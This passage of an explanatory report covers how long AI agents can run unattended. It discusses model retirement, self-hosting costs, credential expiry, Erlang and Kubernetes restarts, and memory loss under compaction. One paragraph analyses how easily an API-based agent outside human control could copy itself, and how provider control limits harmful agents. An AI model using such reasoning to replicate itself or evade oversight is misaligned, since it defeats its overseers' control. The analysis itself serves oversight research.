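OpenAI therefore never carried out the cut-off, but for three months developers who had no part in the decision could not tell whether their tool would keep its models. Those who moved early did work that turned out to be unnecessary, and those who waited depended on a negotiation they could not see. An agent in the same position could have read the announcement but could not have predicted the outcome. Keeping a second provider configured and tested is a sensible precaution, though it doubles the number of accounts to maintain.

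### What open weights leave to look after

No company can retire a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and with the same serving software and settings it will be the same model in ten years. TecAdmin recommends self-hosting open models to avoid forced migrations. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its closed models long term and hopes to make past models available again, but customers cannot use them until it does.

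The file needs a machine to run it, usually one with a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many calculations in parallel. The operating system controls the GPU through a driver, a program that has to match both the operating system and the libraries that use the GPU. A routine system upgrade can therefore leave the GPU unusable until someone installs a matching driver. A container image doesn't prevent this, because the driver is normally installed on the host machine, not in the image. The serving software runs on top of the driver, loads the weights and answers requests much as a provider's API would, and it decays like any other software.

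When any of these parts fails, the agent loses its model, as in a provider outage. A supervisor can restart crashed serving software. Fixing a wrong driver requires an ordinary script that restores the previous version, or another model that still works.

A dead GPU needs a person to replace it. If nobody does, it limits the agent's lifetime in the same way as the expired bank card in the first section. Suppose each GPU fails at a rate of 0.1 per year. A machine with one GPU would then run for ten years on average before the GPU failed. Large models need several GPUs, and the failure of any one can stop the model. With eight, the average time to the first failure falls to 15 months. At that assumed rate, hardware failures would interrupt an eight-GPU machine about as often as retirements interrupt many rented models, but without two months' warning.

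The operator can rent a machine from a hosting company, which replaces broken hardware, but the operator then has an account and a monthly bill again. Some hosts rent out access to a running model instead of a machine, so the operator also has to deal with retirement dates again. DigitalOcean, for example, emails customers 14 days before it retires a model, and once the model is retired, requests to it fail with a "model not found" error. Unlike with a closed model, the customer can run the same weights somewhere else.

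### Comparing the costs

For a quiet agent, renting a model can cost less than the electricity to run one. A computer with a GPU that draws 200 watts on average uses 4.8 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs 72 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. With fresh sessions, the shop's idle agent uses 100,000 to 240,000 tokens a day. At the prices TecAdmin collected in December 2026, those tokens cost 1 to 2.4 cents on GPT-6 Luna and 20 to 48 cents on the much larger GPT-6.2 Sol. If every heartbeat includes the full history, the daily cost on Sol rises to $9.60, and buying the hardware may make sense if the shop can afford it. A provider may charge less for text it has recently processed, which would reduce the $9.60.

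Busy agents cost much more. Binksmith puts the AI Village's bill at around $10,000 a month for more than 15 agents that each run 20 hours a week, or nearly $8 per agent per hour, including the computers they use. Self-hosting, by contrast, has mostly fixed costs, so it pays off only if the machine is busy.

### How far open models trail

Owning the weights helps only if the model is good enough for the job. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. That gap is short compared with the lifetimes of rented models. GPT-5 will be 16 months old when OpenAI shuts it down. On this estimate, an agent that loses GPT-5 could switch to an open model about as capable as a closed one released a year after GPT-5.

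That comparison makes self-hosting look better than it is, because it uses the best open models, which may be far too large for a computer under a shop counter. A smaller open model will trail by more. The general lag also doesn't measure how well an open model handles long tasks with many tool calls, where small errors can add up. An open model that runs on modest hardware may well be adequate for sorting order mail, but an agent that has to repair its own code probably needs a stronger one.

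### Agents with no weights of their own

An agent that calls a commercial model can run on a new machine without installing model weights there, a step that Kinniment and colleagues' definition of autonomous replication requires. Anyone can download its harness, and the provider runs the model, so only the agent's persistent files are unique to it. An ordinary operator can therefore easily restore the shop's agent on a cheap replacement computer from a small backup. If such an agent were outside human control, it would also need much less skill and hardware to copy itself than one that had to move a large model.

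An agent that relies on a commercial model is currently cheap to set up and easy to restore, but the provider can cut it off at any time. The provider receives every request, holds the account and takes the payment. If only a few companies sell models that can manage long tasks, those companies could stop most agents of this kind. How well this protects against harmful agents depends partly on whether providers can tell them from the many legitimate programs that also run day and night. It also depends on how far open-weight models lag behind commercial ones, because providers' control weakens as freely available models become good enough to replace theirs.

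| Fault | Closed model through a provider's API | Open weights on a rented machine | Open weights on the operator's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement of the model | Operator or agent, by moving to another model before the date | Does not occur | Does not occur |
| Company ends the customer's access | Only the company can restore it; the operator can use another provider | Operator, by moving the file to another host | Does not occur |
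| Changed settings, tool formats or replies | Operator or agent, while a working model remains | Operator or agent, by restoring the old serving software | Operator or agent, by restoring the old serving software |
| Wrong driver or crashed serving software | Provider | Operator, a supervisor or a recovery script | Operator, a supervisor or a recovery script |
| Broken GPU | Provider | Hosting company | A person with a replacement card |
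| Loss of the weights file | Provider | Operator or a script, from a backup | Operator or a script, from a backup |
| Power cut | Provider | Hosting company | Electricity company or operator |
| Unpaid bill | Whoever controls the payment account | Whoever controls the payment account | Whoever pays for the electricity |

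## Expiring credentials, accounts and platform rules

An agent proves its right to use each service with a credential, such as a password, key or certificate. Like models, many credentials have a set end date, after which they stop working even though nothing has broken. Restarting the program doesn't help, because it loads the same expired credential again.

### What expires, and when

A TLS certificate is a file that lets a browser or other program check that it has reached the real owner of a web address. The shop's agent needs one only if other computers connect to it, so suppose the courier now sends delivery updates to a web address on the shop's machine. An API key is a long password for programs. OAuth is a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. After the person signs in and approves, the program receives a short-lived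 access token and a refresh token that it can exchange for new access tokens. Package registries such as npm, which the code-hosting company GitHub runs, issue tokens to the people and programs that publish on them.

The token lifetimes in the next table come from Microsoft's *Refresh tokens*, GitHub's *Enforcing policies for personal access tokens in your enterprise* and GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). The certificate figure is the default in *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* by Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates. The last four rows have no single issuer and show usual practice.

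| Item | Present lifetime | Who or what renews it |
|---|---|---|
| TLS certificate from Let's Encrypt | 90 days | Software |
| Microsoft refresh token | 90 days by default, 24 hours for some kinds of app | Software, at each use |
| GitHub fine-grained token | Up to 366 days under the default policy for organisations | A person |
| GitHub classic token | No required end date | Nothing to renew |
| npm token that can publish | 7 days by default, 90 at most | A person |
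| Model provider's API key | Usually no end date unless someone sets one | Nothing to renew |
| Domain name | One to ten years | Registrar, while payment works |
| Payment card | Typically three to five years | Bank and cardholder |
| Identity check | No fixed date; the company decides when to ask | The account's owner |

Expiry rules for refresh tokens vary most from one company to another. *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025), a working draft at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, says the OAuth 2.0 standard has no binding language on when they expire. Microsoft issues a new refresh token every time a program uses the old one, so an agent that reads a mailbox every day can stay logged in indefinitely. But if the shopkeeper changes the mailbox password after a suspicious email, Microsoft revokes the refresh tokens that an installed program obtained with that password,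 and somebody has to sign in again. Microsoft doesn't revoke them if the password merely expires.

Google's rules can be much stricter for home-made agents. Refresh tokens expire after seven days if the developer has left the app in "Testing" status, according to Google's forum advisor in a reply to Shiya (2025), *Refresh Token expire in 7 days*. Tokens for testing apps that request only a name, email address and profile may instead expire after six months without use, according to the advisor's reply to Grigore (2024), *Refresh token expiration time*.

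An agent can also lose a token through its own mistakes. GitHub revokes any valid GitHub token that someone pushes to a public repository, according to its *Token expiration and revocation*. It also keeps only ten tokens for each combination of user, app and permissions, and revokes the oldest when an app creates more. An agent that signs in again for each task, instead of reusing a saved token, could therefore disable a token that another part of its stack still uses.

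### Why certificates are getting shorter

The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the rules for publicly trusted certificates. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), adopted that April, cuts their maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Twenty-five issuers voted in favour and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes.

The Forum argues mainly that a certificate records facts as they stood on the day it was issued. A domain can change hands while its former owner still holds a valid certificate for it, and a shorter lifetime limits how long that can last. Issuers can revoke a certificate early, but the Forum considers revocation unreliable because browsers often can't check a certificate's status promptly and accurately. Short lifetimes also make it quicker to abandon encryption that turns out to be weak.

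DigiCert's *How the 199 day limit affects reissues duplicates and renewals* lists the maximum certificate lifetimes as 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029. According to Hicks's *47-Day TLS Certificates*, updated in November 2026, the 200-day limit is in force and the later dates stand. Let's Encrypt is shortening its certificates' lifetimes ahead of these limits, on the dates given in *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*. It accepts renewal about two thirds of the way through a certificate's life as good practice, and the last column shows how much time that leaves to repair a failed renewal.

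| From | Maximum for any public certificate | Let's Encrypt default | Days left at renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days | 30 |
| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days | 21 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days | 21 |
| 16 February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days | 15 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days | 15 |

The change will affect some organisations sooner. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025) lists a 90-day limit from 31 December 2026, because the university's supplier is adopting separate Google Chrome rules. Stanford University tells its staff that older certificates keep their original expiry dates, so a 398-day certificate issued the day before the first reduction remains valid until mid-April 2027.

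### How software renews a certificate

Let's Encrypt issues certificates through a protocol called ACME, in which a program on the operator's side, the client, deals with the issuer's server. It works as follows:

1. The client creates a pair of cryptographic keys, one private and one public, and uses them to register an account with the issuer. It does this once.
2. The client sends an order that lists the domain names the certificate should cover.
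3. The issuer replies with a challenge, which includes a random token. The client has to publish a value based on the token somewhere that only a person or program in control of the domain can change. It can put a file on the website, add a text record to the domain's DNS entries (the internet's address book), or give a special reply to a TLS connection.
4. The client publishes the value and notifies the issuer, whose servers check it from outside.
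5. The client creates a new pair of keys and sends the issuer the public one. The issuer signs a certificate for it and makes it available to download.
6. The client installs the certificate and reloads the web server. A timer repeats the process from step 2 before the certificate expires.

The issuer checks only control of the domain, so renewal doesn't involve a bank, a phone or an identity document. Renewal doesn't use the model either, so it continues during a provider outage.

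A fixed renewal timer can fail when certificate lifetimes get shorter. Let's Encrypt warns that renewing every 60 days, as some clients do, will no longer be enough. That schedule leaves 30 days to spare with a 90-day certificate and four with a 64-day certificate, but with a 45-day certificate the site would have no valid certificate for 15 days out of every 60. A client that supports ACME Renewal Information avoids this because it gets the renewal time from the issuer instead of a fixed setting.

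Once a client has proved that it controls a domain, Let's Encrypt currently accepts that proof for 30 days, but it will cut this to 7 hours in 2028. Practically every renewal will then need a new proof, so the client will need working access to the website or the DNS settings each time. Let's Encrypt planned to introduce a method in 2026, DNS-PERSIST-01, in which the operator sets one DNS record and never has to change it.

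### Renewals that need a person

npm has moved in the opposite direction, towards more human involvement. Its tokens for automated publishing can bypass two-factor authentication (2FA), in which a person confirms an action with a second proof of identity such as a phone or security key. Until recently a program could use one of these tokens to create the next. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), dated 31 July, ended that: creating a token now requires an interactive 2FA challenge. GitHub's reason was that an attacker with a leaked token could create new ones and take over the account. The same rule means that an honest agent needs a person at least every 90 days if it publishes with a token.

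When a payment card expires, the bank sends a replacement to the cardholder. Someone then has to enter the new details with each company that charges the card, although some card networks pass them on automatically. A registrar can renew a domain name every year without anyone's attention, but it needs a working payment method and a registrant it can contact.

Identity checks are the hardest to plan for. A payment company or model provider may ask an account's owner for a passport, a company registration document or a code sent to a phone, at sign-up or when something about the account changes. The check is on the person or company that opened the account, so software cannot complete it on its own behalf.

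### Calculating an agent's shelf life

The earliest expiry that only a person can prevent sets an upper limit on how long an agent can run unattended. Written out, the limit is

T = the smallest value of (expiry date − start date), taken over the credentials that need a person

Suppose the shopkeeper leaves the agent alone from 1 December 2026. The agent also publishes a small order-form plug-in to npm. The three renewable credentials at the top of the table all began their 90-day periods that morning.

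| Credential | Expires | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the courier's updates | 1 March 2027 | ACME client, around 30 January |
| Mailbox login (Microsoft refresh token) | 1 March 2027 if unused | Replaced whenever the agent uses it |
| npm publishing token | 1 March 2027 | Shopkeeper, with 2FA |
| Payment card | 31 May 2027 | Bank and shopkeeper |
| Domain name | 20 August 2027 | Registrar, which charges the card |

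The agent can do all its work unattended for at most 90 days, because the npm token then expires. If the shopkeeper can do without updates to the plug-in, the limit becomes 181 days, when the card expires on 31 May. The model provider can't collect its next payment after that, and the agent stops. The domain's automatic renewal in August would also fail because the card has expired. Once the domain lapsed, the ACME client could no longer prove control of it and so couldn't renew the certificate.

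The deadline changes what better repair is worth. The survival formula from the first section had no end date. If the agent must stop at time T in any case, its mean survival becomes

mean survival = (1 − e^(−λ(1 − c)T)) / (λ(1 − c))

where λ is again the fault rate and c the repair coverage. With one fault a week and a deadline of 181 days, or about 26 weeks, the formula gives:

| Repair coverage c | Mean survival, no deadline | Mean survival, 181-day deadline |
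|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 weeks | 9.2 weeks |
| 0.99 | 100 weeks | 22.8 weeks |
| 0.999 | 1,000 weeks | 25.5 weeks |

At 90% coverage the deadline hardly matters, since most agents fail before reaching it. Raising coverage from 99% to 99.9% multiplies mean survival by ten if there is no deadline, but adds less than three weeks if there is one. At that point, better code repair would help the shop almost not at all, while a new card would help it a great deal.

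Staggered expiry dates shorten the time an agent can run before a credential expires. If n credentials each last for a period L and their expiry dates fall at random, the average wait for the first expiry is L/(n + 1). An agent with five one-year credentials reaches its first expiry after two months on average. Renewing all five on the same day would give it a full year.

### When the rules change before the date

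The date on a credential is only the latest day it can work, because the issuer may change the rules first. npm provides a well-documented example:

- In October 2025 GitHub limited new publishing tokens to 90 days. Previously their owners could make them last indefinitely.
- In November it disabled the creation of older "classic" tokens and applied the limit to existing newer ones. Any publishing token due to expire after 3 February 2026 would now expire on that day, according to GitHub's *npm security update* (2025).
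- On 9 December it revoked every classic token, as GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) records. The original date had been 19 November. People who log in by hand now get a session of two hours.
- On 31 July 2026 it announced that tokens that bypass 2FA could no longer create other tokens.
- Around January 2027 it plans to stop these tokens from publishing directly. They will still be able to upload a new version, which becomes public only after a person approves it with 2FA, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

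If someone set up an agent in the summer of 2025 with a token that had no end date, the token would have stopped working within about eight months. In the worked example, the January change would stop the plug-in's direct updates a month or two before the token expired.

The failure is hard to interpret from the error alone. CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds, shows the message in *npm is seeing error code E401 / 401 unauthorized from NPM registry*. It contains a status code and the word "Unauthorized" but doesn't mention a policy change. An agent could probably find the explanation by searching the web, but it would still need a person to create the new token.

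npm does leave a route for automation. In trusted publishing, npm accepts a short-lived proof of identity from an approved build service, so the publisher has no token to store or renew. Someone has to set it up with 2FA, and the agent would have to send its releases through that service instead of publishing from the computer under the counter. An operator who made the switch before leaving would remove the 90-day limit from the calculation altogether.

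Rules can also end a whole type of credential. After 8 July 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped offering certificates that identify the program making a connection. Changing the renewal timer would not have helped an agent that depended on one, though Let's Encrypt had announced the end beforehand.

### Keys that keep working for years

Many credentials have no expiry date or stay valid longer than they should. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) tracked keys and passwords that developers had accidentally published on GitHub and that still worked when the company found them in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% still worked a year later. Of the secrets found in 2025, 77% were still valid, which suggests that owners who don't replace a leaked key early rarely replace it later.

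GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming numbers. The sample is also skewed towards careless owners and leaves out secrets whose validity can't be checked automatically, which make up 46% of the critical ones. Even so, the retest is a direct measurement, and its result would be unlikely if most issuers enforced expiry dates. The company's explanation is that teams avoid replacing credentials for fear of causing an outage.

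AI tools are adding to the number of leaked credentials. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 newly exposed credentials for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. It also found secrets in 3.2% of code changes made with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public changes, though it attributes the leaks partly to the people who approve the changes. An agent that publishes its own GitHub token loses it straight away, but a leaked key for another service may keep working, letting strangers run up charges until the account reaches its spending limit and the agent stops.

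How long an agent can run unattended before its credentials expire therefore varies widely. An agent that needs only a model key, a Microsoft mailbox and a new payment card might not face a fixed deadline for three years or more, while one that reads its mail through a Google app still in testing would stop after a week.

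## Automatic restart and recovery, and what it cannot fix

Restarting a program clears many faults, but it doesn't fix an expired credential. Engineers automated restarts decades before language models, and agents now rely on the same mechanisms. For example, a supervisor process restarts OpenClaw five seconds after a crash.

### Why restarting works so often

*Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) gives the standard explanation of what restarting can and cannot fix. Jim Gray, who worked at Tandem, a maker of computers designed to keep running when a part failed, sorted software faults by what happens on a second attempt. A repeatable fault, which he called a Bohrbug, comes back every time the program does the same thing. A transient fault, or Heisenbug, usually disappears on retry because it depended on a passing condition, such as a full disk or two operations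 finishing in an unusual order.

Testing removes most repeatable faults before release, so Gray expected the faults left in mature software to be mostly transient. He checked this against the error logs of a spooler, a program that queues print jobs. Tandem ran the spooler as cooperating processes, each of which stopped as soon as it detected a fault and left a partner to retry the operation. Of 132 software faults, only one also stopped the partner.

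Retrying gave the spooler a repair coverage of 99.2%, which multiplies mean survival by 132 under the survival formula from the first section. Gray also cites a study of IBM's MVS operating system, whose recovery routines succeeded 76% of the time, and says they made failures four times rarer. But only about 90% of the faults had a recovery routine. Counting the faults without one as failures lowers coverage to about 68% and the gain to a factor of three.

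The spooler result probably overstates how well restarting works. It comes from one well-tested program, and the log contains only faults the program detected. A script an agent wrote last week has had little testing, so more of its faults will be repeatable.

Gray also studied failures of whole machines, using seven months of reports from more than 2,000 Tandem systems. He estimated that fewer than one in a thousand of about 50,000 hardware faults had interrupted service. He then set aside new products with recurring problems and systems without duplicate disks, which left 107 failures. System administration (maintenance, operation and configuration) caused 42% of them, and software caused 25%. Automatic recovery had dealt with nearly all the hardware faults, so administration by people had become the largest cause of failure. Its true share may be higher, since Gray suspected that operators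 underreported their own mistakes.

### Erlang's supervisors

Erlang is a programming language that the telecoms company Ericsson developed for telephone equipment. Armstrong (2003), one of its creators, described its approach to errors in his doctoral thesis. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that communicate only by sending messages. If a process meets a condition its programmer did not plan for, it should stop at once, a policy Armstrong calls "let it crash". Another process then deals with the failure:

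1. A worker process, which does the actual job, crashes.
2. Erlang sends the reason to a supervisor process linked to the worker. If the worker's whole computer fails, the supervisor receives the same kind of message, so one mechanism covers both software and hardware faults.
3. The supervisor starts a new worker from a written specification of how to start, stop and restart it.
4. If workers keep crashing, the supervisor stops all of them and then itself. Another supervisor above it treats this as a failure of its own.

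Supervisors that watch other supervisors form a supervision tree. *Supervisor Behaviour*, in Erlang's standard library documentation, describes several restart strategies. "One for one" restarts only the process that failed, which suits independent jobs such as reading mail and tracking parcels. "One for all" restarts every process under the supervisor. "Rest for one" restarts the failed process and any that started after it, which would suit a shop agent in which one process logs in to the mailbox and later ones use its connection.

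Each supervisor also limits how many restarts it will make within a given period. The default is one restart in five seconds, while Armstrong's example allows five in 1,000 seconds. The limit is a crude test for repeatable faults, since a transient fault rarely recurs within seconds. Fritchie (2003) remarked in *Let some other process fix the error (Long)*, a mailing-list post, that the reason for a crash is useful for the log but makes almost no difference to what the supervisor does.

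With a limit of ten restarts in one second, a process can keep crashing and restarting up to ten times a second, filling the logs until someone intervenes. Limits also multiply across levels of the supervision tree, so if two levels each allow ten restarts, a crashing process can restart 100 times before the whole program stops.

Restarting a worker also erases whatever it held in memory. Armstrong demonstrates this with a small storage program. He stores a value, crashes the program by dividing by zero, and asks for the value after the automatic restart. The program is running normally, but the value is gone. This loss is also part of why restarting works, because the data that led to the crash disappears too.

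Armstrong's method goes beyond restarting. If a system can't do a task, it should try a simpler one. For example, the shop's agent could send customers a fixed acknowledgement when it can't reach its model, but only if someone has already written that fallback.

### Kubernetes and the control loop

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs containers across a group of machines. An operator writes down the desired state, such as "one copy of the shop's agent should be running", and programs called controllers maintain it. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat. A controller repeatedly compares the current state with the desired state and acts to reduce the difference. If the machine running the agent dies, a controller finds no working copy and requests a new one, which can start on another machine. The controller does not need to work out why the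 old copy disappeared.

Comparing states catches a missing program but not one that is running and stuck. For this, Kubernetes has three kinds of health check, or probe, which Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes:

| Probe | What it checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | Has the program finished starting? | Kubernetes stops the container and applies its restart policy |
| Liveness | Is the program still making progress? | Kubernetes restarts the container after repeated failures |
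| Readiness | Can the program take requests now? | Kubernetes stops sending it requests but leaves it running |

A liveness probe could help the shopkeeper in the first section, who couldn't tell an idle agent from a stopped one. The probe might check whether the harness has completed a heartbeat in the last hour. If it instead checked whether the model had answered, a provider outage would make Kubernetes restart a healthy harness repeatedly, and the agent would lose any unsaved work.

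When a container crashes, Kubernetes restarts it immediately. If it keeps crashing, Kubernetes waits 10 seconds before the next restart and doubles the delay each time, up to five minutes. The delay resets after the container runs for ten minutes without trouble. Kubernetes shows the status of a container in this cycle as "CrashLoopBackOff". A sample listing in the documentation shows a container that still wasn't working after 200 restarts in two days and nine hours.

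The delay between restarts keeps a failing container from overloading the program that manages containers on each machine. Kubernetes' *KEP-5593*, a proposal to make the maximum delay adjustable, notes that the delay is the same whatever caused the crash.

### Restarting early, and diagnosing first

Crash-only software has no separate shutdown procedure, so it always stops by crashing and starts by recovering. Its recovery code is therefore tested in routine use, not just in emergencies. In his doctoral thesis, Candea combined this design with microreboots, which restart one component instead of the whole program. He found that microrebooting at the slightest sign of trouble, without any diagnosis, improved availability even when many of the alarms were false. If a microreboot takes one second and a diagnosis takes ten minutes, 600 needless microreboots take no longer than one diagnosis.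 Needless restarts are a bigger problem for an agent in the middle of a task, which may have to pay for the same model calls twice.

Software rejuvenation means restarting a healthy program on a schedule, before it fails. It helps with faults that build up gradually, such as a memory leak, in which a program reserves memory and never releases it. A harness that leaks 50 megabytes a day would fill 8 gigabytes of free memory in about 160 days. A weekly restart would limit the leak to 350 megabytes. Like other preventive maintenance, rejuvenation helps only if the fault rate rises with time since the last restart. If the rate is constant, as the survival formula assumes, a freshly started program is as likely to fail as an old one.

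IBM's autonomic-computing programme, which began in 2001, aimed to build computer systems that manage themselves. Its control loop monitors the system, analyses the measurements, plans a response and executes it, so unlike a plain restart it includes a diagnosis. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge, such as policies and past measurements, and engineers call the loop MAPE-K after the initials.

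Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested how much diagnosing failures helps agents recover. They built a harness that classifies each failure and picks a matching response. It retries after a timeout, repairs a badly formed request and fetches fresh data when its information is stale. On 100 tasks with deliberately injected faults, it completed 98.8%, compared with 94.5% for a harness that only retried. When only one recovery attempt was allowed, the figures were 94.0% and 85.3%. The comparison somewhat favours the new harness, because the researchers chose both the faults and the classes it used to sort them. The main tests also used simple, predictable tools instead of live services.

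### Durable execution

A restarted agent that has lost track of its progress may repeat expensive work or leave it unfinished. Durable execution addresses this by saving progress after each step, so the program can continue from the last saved point. Cloudflare, which rents out computing capacity, sells a version for agents. According to its *Long-running agents*, each agent has a permanent identity and storage but runs only when it has something to do. It goes to sleep after about two minutes idle, and a message, an email or a scheduled alarm wakes it.

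Cloudflare can also stop a running agent at any time, for example to install an update. The agent keeps its saved state, database tables, scheduled tasks and checkpoints, but loses its variables in memory, running timers and unfinished network requests. If one of those requests was a call to the model, the agent loses the answer. Developers can keep an agent awake while it waits a few minutes for a reply. For jobs that take hours or days, Cloudflare recommends starting the job, letting the agent sleep and waking it when the result arrives.

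Recovery is only partly automatic. The developer decides when to save a checkpoint and writes the function that runs after an interruption. If the shop's agent emails a customer about a refund and stops before recording that it did so, it might send the email again on recovery. Cloudflare lets developers give each job a unique label so that a repeated request does not start the same job twice, but they still have to handle an interruption between sending the email and saving the checkpoint.

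For databases, Gray combined restarts with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. A restarted process could then undo half-finished work and begin again, but an agent that has sent an email can't undo it this way.

Durable execution reduces the work lost in a crash by saving more of the agent's state, but a restart then fixes fewer faults. If a damaged record in that saved state causes the crash, the restarted agent loads the same record and crashes again.

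### One expired key in two systems

Suppose the shopkeeper set an expiry date on the model provider's API key and forgot about it. The key expires at noon. The harness isn't written to handle a refused key, so it crashes, and it crashes again half a second after every restart, when it makes its first model call.

In an Erlang version with two levels of supervisors and default limits, the lower supervisor restarts the harness once. When the harness crashes again within five seconds, that supervisor shuts down. The upper supervisor restarts the lower one, and the same thing happens again. The upper supervisor has then reached its own limit, so it shuts down too and the program ends. This takes about two seconds. The error log records that the provider refused the key, but nobody is there to read it.

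Kubernetes lengthens the delay between restarts for about five minutes and then keeps it at the maximum. From then on, it restarts the harness roughly every five minutes, or about 288 times a day, with the same expired key.

Neither system brings the agent back. If the shopkeeper returns a month later and replaces the key where the container reads it, the Kubernetes version starts working again within about five minutes, but someone has to restart the Erlang version by hand unless an outside supervisor has been restarting the whole program.

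The difference matters more for temporary faults, and small details of the harness can change the outcome:

| Fault | Erlang, default limits | Kubernetes, default delays |
|---|---|---|
| Crash from a rare timing error | Recovers after one restart | Recovers after one restart |
| Two-hour provider outage, crash after every start | Stops within seconds | Recovers within about five minutes of the outage ending |
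| Expired key, crash after every start | Stops within seconds | Retries about every five minutes without end |
| Expired key, crash only at each half-hourly heartbeat | Restarts 48 times a day without end | Restarts 48 times a day without end |
| Expired key, harness logs the error and keeps running | Does nothing | Does nothing unless a probe detects it |

Neither Erlang nor Kubernetes recognizes a crash every 30 minutes as repeated failure. Crashes that far apart never exceed Erlang's default limit, or even Armstrong's, which covers a longer period. Kubernetes treats each as a first crash because the container has run for more than ten minutes since its last restart.

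Endless retrying is the better default for an unattended agent, because a temporary outage should not stop it for good. Erlang programmers can get the same result by making the worker wait and retry before it crashes. Erlang's restart limit suits a system with someone on call, because a complete stop is easier to spot than a program that keeps restarting.

Kubernetes also has a newer option, still in beta, that restarts a container only if it exits with particular codes. A programmer could make the agent exit with a distinct code when its key is refused, which would prevent the useless retries. The programmer would have to anticipate the fault, though, and the agent would still need a new key.

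### When the specification is out of date

All of these systems return a program to a state that somebody specified, and none of them can detect when the specification has become wrong. Armstrong defines an error as a departure from the behaviour in the specification, and tells programmers that their code "must faithfully reproduce any errors in the specification". In the shop's case, the specification includes the API key, the name of the model and the fields of the courier's tracking page, all of which were correct when someone wrote them down. After the key expires or the provider retires the model, every successful restart restores a configuration that no longer works.

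Suppose faults arrive once a week, nine in ten of them are transient, and restarting clears 99% of the transient ones. Coverage is then 89.1%, and the survival formula gives a mean survival of 9.2 weeks. Clearing every transient fault would raise that only to 10 weeks. Halving the share of faults that restarting can't fix, from 10% to 5%, would raise it to almost 17. Most of the remaining gain therefore has to come from correcting the code or configuration. Kubernetes' documentation leaves that work to the user, advising them to read the logs, review the configuration and debug the application.

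A specification can also miss a fault. If the courier renames a field and the agent's tool starts returning blanks, the process keeps running and passes its health checks while customers get useless answers. Suresh Babu and Agrawal call this a silent failure. Adding a step that verified each answer eliminated silent failures in their controlled test, but someone has to define a correct answer, and that definition can also go out of date.

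Automatic recovery can undo a repair. If the shop's agent fixes its tracking tool by editing the code inside a running Kubernetes container, the next restart creates a new container from the old image, and the fix is lost. To make the repair last, the agent has to change the image or the configuration that Kubernetes works from. Some agent runtimes, such as Wactorz, have their own supervisor, and a lasting repair has to change whatever that supervisor restarts from. An agent with permission to change its own specification can also break it, and the recovery system would keep restoring the broken version.

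## Errors that build up in an agent's memory

When a supervisor restarts an agent, the harness reloads the agent's memory, including any mistakes in it. The agent wrote most of that memory itself while working. An error it saved to memory in March can therefore still affect its work in June, even though every process passes its health checks.

### How an agent remembers

Most long-running agents, like the shop's agent in the first section, rely on compaction when the context window fills up and on notes that the harness loads from disk. Those notes grow, and in an unattended agent the model has to shorten them too.

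The AI Village combines these steps in one scheme, which Binksmith describes:

1. After every 40 actions, such as clicks or messages, the harness prompts the agent to consolidate, meaning to write down whatever it wants to keep.
2. The harness adds this entry to the end of the agent's memory and starts a fresh session. The agent now sees its notes but no longer sees the events behind them.
3. When the memory passes a set length, the harness makes the agent rewrite it to be shorter, though not drastically so.

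An agent can lose a fact at two points in this scheme, by leaving it out of the new entry or by cutting it in a rewrite. If it notices the gap, it can ask a search tool, and another model answers from the full transcript. But an agent rarely searches for something it has no record of, so it can stop using an account even though the login still works. Binksmith mentions that an agent sometimes stops noting that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again.

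### The arithmetic of loss

Suppose each consolidation drops a particular fact with probability p. The chance that the fact survives n consolidations is

(1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn)

If each consolidation has a 1% chance of dropping a fact, the fact has a 37% chance of surviving 100 consolidations and an even chance of surviving 69. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile of the Village agent that runs on Google's model of that name, reports 176 computer actions an hour, so 100 consolidations take about 23 hours of running. At that pace, a fact has a 90% chance of lasting a year of continuous running only if each consolidation has no more than about a 1 in 370,000 chance of dropping it.

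The formula suits a harness that replaces the whole history with a new summary each time. It is too pessimistic for the Village, where an ordinary consolidation only adds to the notes. If one consolidation in ten triggered a rewrite, it would take about 230 hours to reach 100 rewrites.

Losing a fact also matters less if the agent can find it again. If the agent loses a fact with probability p and recovers a lost one with probability q from one consolidation to the next, then in the long run it has the fact q / (p + q) of the time. With p at 1% and q at 9%, that is 90%. If q is zero, the agent eventually loses the fact for good.

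### What summaries drop

Measured losses are much higher than 1%. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) planted 20 project rules, such as a limit of seven retries, in a simulated 88-turn conversation and then compacted it repeatedly. On average, 91% of the rules survived one round, 62% survived two and 46% survived three, a loss of about 23% per round. The model carried on confidently and broke the rules it had lost. The test was severe, since three rounds cut the text to about a thirtieth of its length, and Zahn and Chana were proposing their own memory system as an alternative. But a survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), estimates that a 350-turn chat history goes through at least three summary cycles in a week.

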